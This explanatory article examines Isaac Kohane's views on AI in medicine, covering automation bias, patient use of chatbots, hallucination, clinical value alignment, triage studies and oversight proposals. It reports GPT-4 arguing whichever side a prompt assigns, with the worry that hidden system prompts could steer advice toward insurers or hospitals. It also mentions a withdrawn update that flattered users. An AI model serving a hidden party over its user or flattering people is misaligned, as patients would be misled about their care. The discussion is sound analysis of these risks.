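Kohane himself has doubts about relying on a human in the loop. He told Few & Far Between that people become lazy whenever an automated process mostly works, and gave his own driving as an example. When his Tesla is on Autopilot, he wiggles the wheel to prove he is in control and then looks at his phone. The car's cameras detect this, and the car warns him, then switches Autopilot off if he continues.

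He suggested something similar for doctors. Software could insert a fake but alarming item into a patient's record, and doctors who failed to react would go back for training. A hospital would have to make sure that nobody treated a real patient on the basis of the fake item.

His other example is from the 1990s. A committee at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston spent hours discussing the right dose of an expensive anti-nausea drug for cancer patients. Kohane's colleague David Bates then had to enter something in the hospital's ordering system, so he put in a default dose and frequency. According to Kohane, 95 percent of doctors never changed it. This suggests that doctors may be poor supervisors, but it is also the most convincing mechanism for his claim about weaker doctors. If nearly everyone accepts the default, it can improve or worsen nearly everyone's prescribing.

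In 2025 Kohane sounded less worried. He told Microsoft Research that doctors used the models on their phones to jog their memories and would evaluate the answers independently. A trial that year suggests his earlier worry was justified. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For one group, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice.

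All the doctors in that trial had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training clearly did not solve the problem, though it may have helped; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. WBUR (2025) reported that many new doctors say nobody has trained them to use AI, though Stanford now requires such training for all its medical students.

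Checking an AI's work also depends on doctors keeping their own skills. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

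The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Software that marks a video is also very different from a chatbot. But losing a fifth of detections within months is worrying. The risk may be greater for students, who have not yet developed the skill. Chen told the Stanford Department of Medicine that AI could be the best teacher a student has ever had, but students who misuse it miss the point.

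### Patients who have no doctor to ask

Kohane wants doctors to supervise AI, but he is also open to patients using it alone. He told Yang and colleagues in 2023 that it gave people a "flawed resource" that could help them decide whether to seek medical advice. He had earlier told Labenz that even with its faults it was much better than what patients had, as long as they eventually talked to a doctor.

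His reason is the state of primary care. A patient lucky enough to have a doctor gets ten or fifteen minutes, leaves with most questions unanswered and may wait six months to ask another. Some questions are simple, such as whether two drugs interact or whether one could be causing a rash. Kohane said in 2025 that people with a health problem now routinely ask AI such questions, in Britain and France as well.

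He made the general argument in *Compared with What?* (2024), whose subtitle proposes measuring AI against "the health care we have." He repeated to Microsoft Research that the standard should be today's medicine, not the medicine people imagine or would like. This is a fair standard, and critics who count only a chatbot's errors leave out doctors' errors and the harm done by waiting. But applying the standard requires measurement, and a shortage of doctors doesn't prove that a chatbot's advice is better than a search engine's, or than waiting.

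The argument for direct use is strongest for people who can't get a doctor, but they are also the least able to meet his condition of seeing one afterwards. And if the AI wrongly reassures someone that a symptom is harmless, that person has no reason to make the appointment that was supposed to catch the mistake.

Kohane advised PBS viewers to look up any authoritative source an AI program cited, because these programs had been known to invent citations. He told them to check with a medical authority before doing anything risky, and to discuss any doubts the program raised about a medication with a doctor rather than stop taking it on their own. He also suggested using common sense as a filter, and he agreed with Yang that too much trust was the main pitfall. The advice about risky steps is the most useful, because people using common sense will catch absurd answers much more easily than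 plausible wrong ones. The advice gives less guidance on the opposite mistake of doing nothing when symptoms are urgent.

In 2025, Carey Goldberg objected that the people using AI for their health are probably better connected and better off, so it may be widening inequality. Kohane answered that Harvard professors were already paying at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for private doctors. This shows that the existing system is unfair, but not that AI makes it fairer.

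### The boy with the tethered cord

Kohane's favorite example of a patient's family using AI is a boy who had headaches and trouble walking and chewing. In the version he gave NEJM AI, no doctor could explain the symptoms, so the boy's mother typed all his medical reports into GPT-4. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place so that it stretches abnormally. She took the scans to a neurosurgeon, who agreed.

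The mother's account in TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* supports the main points. NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Partners in Diagnosis* (2024) later gave her full name, Courtney Hofmann. She began looking for help when her son Alex was four. A dentist suspected he was grinding his teeth, a neurologist diagnosed migraines, and a physical therapist suggested a different structural problem, where the brain meets the spine. After three years, she entered the notes from his MRI scans into ChatGPT line by line. She added that he would not sit cross-legged, which had made her suspect something structural.

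Kohane's account differs from TODAY's in some details. TODAY says only that Hofmann used ChatGPT, whose free version did not run on GPT-4 at the time, so Kohane may have the wrong model. The surgeon, Holly Gilmer, is a woman, though Kohane says "he." On Community Health Center's program, he said one doctor had recommended psychiatric care, which TODAY does not mention. More importantly, Kohane leaves out that Hofmann checked ChatGPT's suggestion before seeing Gilmer. She joined a Facebook group for families of children with the condition and found that their stories sounded like her son's.

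Kohane's account is therefore accurate in outline, and the case shows that a chatbot can help a determined parent find a diagnosis that 17 doctors had missed. One of his hosts called it a model for safe use, which is reasonable because Gilmer confirmed the diagnosis from the scans before she operated. The case can't show how often this happens, since newspapers don't report on parents who get a wrong suggestion and spend months pursuing it. Hofmann also had advantages that most people lack: three years of records, written scan reports and the ability to spot the detail that mattered.

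### How ordinary people fared

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people without those advantages in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

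When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the people who used their normal sources.

The conversations help explain the gap. People often left out important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they did not always notice it. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words. One got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

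This is close to the comparison Kohane asked for, because the control group had the help that people normally use. The models did not improve on it. However, the participants were not ill, and a frightened patient may try harder and ask more follow-up questions. Participants could also use Britain's free public health website, which people elsewhere may not know about. Newer models have since replaced the three that the researchers tested. But the tested models could already identify most of the diagnoses, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap. They also needed to ask for information people had left out, as a good doctor does.

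## The risks he stressed, from invented facts to whose interests a model serves

In 2023 Kohane's public warnings were mostly about models getting facts wrong, though he also raised concerns about whose interests their advice would serve. By 2025 that had become his main concern.

### Invented facts

Kohane told The Cognitive Revolution that he had seen GPT-4 hallucinate and "make up stuff" during his tests. David Shaywitz, who discussed GPT-4 with him at a Harvard event that March, wrote in *Welcome to the AI Irruption* (2023) that when he used the model, it persistently attributed a line from the film *Top Gun* to the wrong character.

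On PBS, Kohane said Google and Microsoft were already working to eliminate invented citations. He sounded more concerned about training data. He told Yang and colleagues that disclosing it was the most important thing AI companies could do. Without that, he could not tell whether a model represented the problems of American patients or had learned largely from Indian data. As an example of how much this can matter, he had told Nathan Labenz that in early 2020, programs that predicted which COVID patients would die performed very differently at hospitals a few hundred miles apart, because the patients were different.

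In December 2023 he told NEJM AI that hallucinations and out-of-date knowledge would be less relevant within a year. He expected a bigger problem when a model's answer is right and "we don't know how to prove that it's right," but he offered no solution. In his best cases, doctors had another way to check the answer. Fruit-fly experiments had already implicated the gene that GPT-4 ranked first, and doctors could re-examine Atul Butte's diagnosis. A treatment for an extremely rare disease is harder to check because there are too few patients for an ordinary trial.

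By 2025 Kohane was telling Microsoft Research that hallucination was "less of an issue" because the rate was falling and doctors evaluated the answers independently. Peter Lee had just said that basic models hallucinated far less than two years earlier, but that newer reasoning models, built for harder problems, hallucinated more than the simpler ones. Neither man gave a rate for medical questions.

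Lee had also hoped to solve the problem with retrieval, in which software finds the relevant parts of a patient's record and adds them to the prompt. This was harder than he expected. Kohane explained that the software choosing the passages relies on rough rules and lacks the model's depth of reasoning. He thought retrieval might be a temporary fix, since newer models can take in a patient's entire record at once.

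Kohane's second reason is weaker, because planted errors misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistan trial. It also doesn't apply to patients who use a model alone. A specialist who wants to jog her memory can reasonably worry less about hallucination than someone with no doctor to ask.

### What he means by alignment

Kohane illustrates his worry about values with a story about his dentist, who had proposed an expensive procedure to him. A few weeks later, Kohane, then in medical training, overheard the dentist say at a party that fixing up his yacht that summer depended on how much he earned from procedures in the spring.

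AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the abstract of a panel Kohane moderated for the American Medical Informatics Association, explains the worry using decision theory. A decision depends on how likely each outcome is and on how good or bad it would be, which is called its utility:

value of an option = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

Patients assume that their doctor uses the patient's utilities. Alignment in Kohane's sense is about whose utilities an AI model uses.

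The formula helps distinguish this risk from the others. A hallucination introduces a false fact, and unrepresentative training data can make the probabilities wrong for some groups of patients. A misaligned model can get the facts and probabilities right and still give bad advice, because it weighs the outcomes as someone other than the patient would. A boy and his insurer might agree that growth hormone would add two centimeters to his height but disagree about whether that was worth the cost.

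In practice the problems overlap. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review that Kohane co-wrote, discusses an equation for estimating kidney function. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but hospitals worried that it delayed Black patients' access to transplants. Weighing accuracy against that delay required a value judgment. Language models leave room for many more such judgments, and OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to fine-tune InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4.

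Kohane worries less about bias than about alignment. He told Lee that nobody can measure the biases of 100,000 doctors, let alone change them, whereas researchers can easily measure a model's biases and correct at least some of them. That helps only if somebody has access to the model, looks for the right bias and has a reason to fix it.

He also distinguishes serving patients from pleasing them. In 2023, he told Shaywitz's audience that GPT-4 acted like one of the most sensitive doctors he had ever met, but that there was "no guarantee that it is such." Two years later, after OpenAI had withdrawn an update that flattered users too much, he told Microsoft Research that being nice to users can conflict with being useful to them.

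Kohane was already concerned about alignment in spring 2023, when he predicted to Labenz that insurers, hospitals and patients would each have their own AI. He wanted patients to control their records and share them with an AI that served them. He noted that Apple's health app, which he had helped with, already let patients download records from about 800 hospitals. In 2025 he traced the idea to Guardian Angel, a 1994 project with his former supervisor Peter Szolovits, and described a program whose only job was to take care of the patient.

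### The boy and the growth hormone

Kohane's main example is a boy who is short, but not abnormally so, with growth hormone on the low side. In his account to Microsoft Research, he and his colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a pediatric endocrinologist and asked whether the boy should receive growth hormone. It made a good case for treatment. In a separate session, they told GPT-4 that it worked for the insurance company, and it made a better case against treatment. The decision was worth tens of thousands of dollars a year.

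In the case Yu and colleagues published, the boy is 14, taller than about 10 percent of boys his age, and his hormone level peaked at 8 nanograms per milliliter in a stimulation test. The usual American cutoff for a normal result is 10, but many other countries use 7, so experts could reasonably disagree. GPT-4 wrote in the doctor's letter that the maturity of his bones meant time for treatment was running out, and in the insurer's letter that it meant he was growing normally.

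The published prompts differ from the ones Kohane described on the podcast:

| Role given to GPT-4 | What the prompt requested | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Pediatric endocrinologist | A letter asking the insurer to approve treatment | A strong recommendation for treatment |
| Insurance representative | A reply to the doctor's request | A refusal |
| The boy's parents | A letter discouraging him from treatment | Reassurance that he did not need it |

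The doctor's and parents' prompts specified the conclusion, and only the insurer's left it open. Kohane may also have asked the neutral question he described, but the published letters show that GPT-4 could argue for whichever side it was given, not that its medical judgment changed.

Kohane's answer is that such instructions could end up in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users usually do not see. Patients who think the advice is neutral would not know to allow for the company's interests, as they can when they know a letter comes from an insurer. The objection that GPT-4 was only following instructions therefore misses his main worry, that it would follow instructions from someone other than the user.

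The case shows how easily a company could do this, but not that any company has. Kohane called current models "much more impartial" than he expected later ones to be. Lee had described a visit to a dermatologist after which a human scribe wrote that a growth on Lee's cheek kept him from wearing a COVID mask safely, though no one had discussed this. The note helped secure full reimbursement. Lee doubted that an AI scribe would have written it. Kohane agreed that it would not "today", but expected hospitals that were losing money to change that. He foresaw similar pressure on any AI that advised against profitable MRI scans.

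Insurers have a motive too. Kohane said at the talk covered by Harvard Magazine that approving 3 percent fewer treatments across the system could redirect billions of dollars. The magazine also reported a 2023 class action that accuses UnitedHealthcare of denying claims with a flawed algorithm. The case does not establish that anyone has secretly instructed a language model to favor an insurer.

Kohane tends to agree with the insurer's answer in this example, because years of treatment would add only a couple of inches to a boy like this and could cause other problems. He considers the letter written for the doctor the worse medical advice. An AI that serves doctors does not necessarily serve patients, and the party trying to save money is sometimes right.

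### Two hundred pairs of patients

Kohane also tested how models choose between patients. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 1,800 simulated patients, according to Kohane (2024), *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, though Harvard Magazine put the number at 1,000. Kohane drew 200 random pairs and decided which patient in each pair a doctor should see first. Each of three models then judged every pair three times.

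He measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Agreement measured | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Kohane, all pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| With Kohane, easy pairs | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| With Kohane, hard pairs | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| With Kohane, all pairs, after 100 examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
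| Between a model's own runs, before the examples | -0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The magazine said the models did well on straightforward cases, which overstates their scores of 0.34 and below. It also praised Claude's consistency, but Claude's runs barely agreed with one another on these pairs. Claude was perfectly consistent in an easier test of 20 pairs drawn from groups with clearly different levels of illness.

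More worryingly, after Kohane showed the models 100 of his own decisions, GPT-4o's decisions matched his more often, but the other two models' decisions matched his less often. A hospital that tried to teach a model its values this way could end up with a model that matches them less closely.

Kohane alone set the reference answers, so low agreement with them does not prove that the models chose badly. Another good doctor might have disagreed with him just as often, but he did not compare his answers with a second doctor's. He acknowledges that there is no single correct standard for such decisions and warns against using the results to rank the models.

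In one pair, a 43-year-old had breast cancer and a 71-year-old had Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o and Claude chose the cancer patient to see the doctor first, while Gemini chose the Alzheimer's patient. When Kohane asked for reasons, all three replies appealed to helping the worst-off, but Gemini's treated the older patient as the worse off. Such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its choice, but they show that two models can justify different choices with the same principle.

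Kohane's summary score, the Alignment Compliance Index, is flawed because a model can score well by making the same unwanted choice every time. The index adds the change in a model's agreement with the doctor to the change in its agreement with itself. When Kohane told the models to favor whichever patient stood to gain more years of healthy life, GPT-4o's answers became perfectly consistent, and it got the highest score in the paper, 1.07, even though its agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

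### The Human Values Project

In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) used triage decisions like these to argue for an international effort to collect far more data on both what clinicians decide and what they think they should decide. According to Mount Sinai, the project also measures models' default responses to ethical dilemmas and how far people can change them.

An audience member at the Harvard Magazine talk asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code. Kohane replied that developers can and should adjust models to local values, and said the project would test them in settings such as rural India and Chinese and American cities. A model trained on what doctors in a poor district do, rather than what they should do, might learn to withhold treatments that the district merely cannot afford.

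*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which Kohane co-wrote, provides measurements of the kind he wanted. It used 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American doctors answered each one once.

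The researchers coded whether each option promoted (+1), violated (-1) or did not affect (0) four values: autonomy, meaning respect for the patient's wishes; the patient's benefit; avoiding harm; and justice. For each value they subtracted one option's code from the other's to get a difference, D. They then found the weights, w, that best explained each model's or doctor's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

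A high weight on autonomy means a tendency to follow the patient's wishes even when they conflict with another value. Finally, the researchers converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

The doctors often disagreed, with no more than 70 percent choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 dilemmas. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the dilemmas. Eight models' priorities fell within the doctors' range. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent of the weight, compared with 44 percent for the doctors as a group.

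The evidence that models have leanings of their own is stronger here than in the growth hormone letters, because the researchers told every model to act as an experienced physician and did not tell it which side to take. But the doctors answered only once, so the study cannot show that a model is more consistent than an individual doctor. Chandak and colleagues' warning about scale is better supported, because everyone who uses the same model gets much the same priorities, whereas priorities vary from doctor to doctor.

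The evidence that some models differ from the doctors in the study is stronger than the evidence for any model's particular values. When other doctors recoded the dilemmas, the ranking of models by how much they differed from the doctors largely held, but the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The study also compared models only with doctors, although Kohane wants models to serve patients' values. OpenAI paid for part of the research, but the result for its own model was unflattering.

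### Who should check a model's values

According to NEJM AI's summary, Kohane said in December 2025 that some models already lean toward conservative treatment and others toward aggressive treatment, and that no regulatory framework examines how those preferences form. He called for a new kind of oversight that puts patients first and combines clinical and technical expertise.

One of his proposals is a label disclosing a clinical AI tool's priorities, such as saving money or respecting patients' choices. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the paper he led that proposes it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that, according to a consensus statement on such labels, no existing organization has the expertise to run them and there are no benchmarks to supply their contents. Chandak and colleagues have begun to build one, but a label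 would need steadier rankings than theirs.

His other proposal, MedLog, would work like an aircraft's black box. For each decision, it would record the circumstances, the patient data and the exact version of the AI. Investigators could use these records to look into a death or notice that a clinic's decisions were becoming strange. The log would show what a model did, though not necessarily why. Unlike the disclosure he requested in 2023, it would not depend on companies revealing their training data.

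Kohane is less clear about who should enforce any of this. He worries that early regulation could focus on the wrong thing. He told Lee and Goldberg that European guests at a conference he organized had complained of hearing only about risk at home. He saw the lack of American rules as a chance for health care leaders to propose their own, but had seen no evidence that they were doing so. At the talk Harvard Magazine covered, he said ethical leadership within the profession mattered more than regulation, and he told his Mount Sinai audience that there was nobody "other than us" to take the lead.

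This is the least convincing part of his argument. His dentist was also a professional, and the hospitals he expects to push AI toward higher bills would help write the rules. Doctors should help define good care, but someone with no financial stake in the bill needs to inspect the labels and logs.

In 2025, when asked for one hope for the next two years, Kohane said he wanted AI agents "acting only on our behalf" as patients. He conceded that they might recommend treatments governments could not afford, and left that problem to politicians and public health officials. His own triage test shows why the problem is hard to set aside. If two patients need the same appointment, both of their agents will request it, and someone will still have to decide who gets it.

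### Wider dangers from AI

Kohane has said much less about AI as a threat to humanity. In a passage that Shaywitz quoted from the 2023 book, Kohane called GPT-4 an "alien agent" and could not decide whether it should be "given the keys to our planet or sealed in a bunker." That spring he told Labenz he was talking about medical alignment, "not end of civilization alignment issues."

He made the same distinction in 2025, when he referred to the paperclip factory, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. He said the question was instead which human values AI would elevate and which it would suppress. He did not argue that the larger danger was unlikely, so his remarks are weak evidence for or against it.

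The catastrophe Kohane described in detail was a medical one. He told Microsoft Research that an AI might routinely set a drug's dose 20 percent too high and raise the complication rate from 1 percent to 5 percent without anyone noticing.
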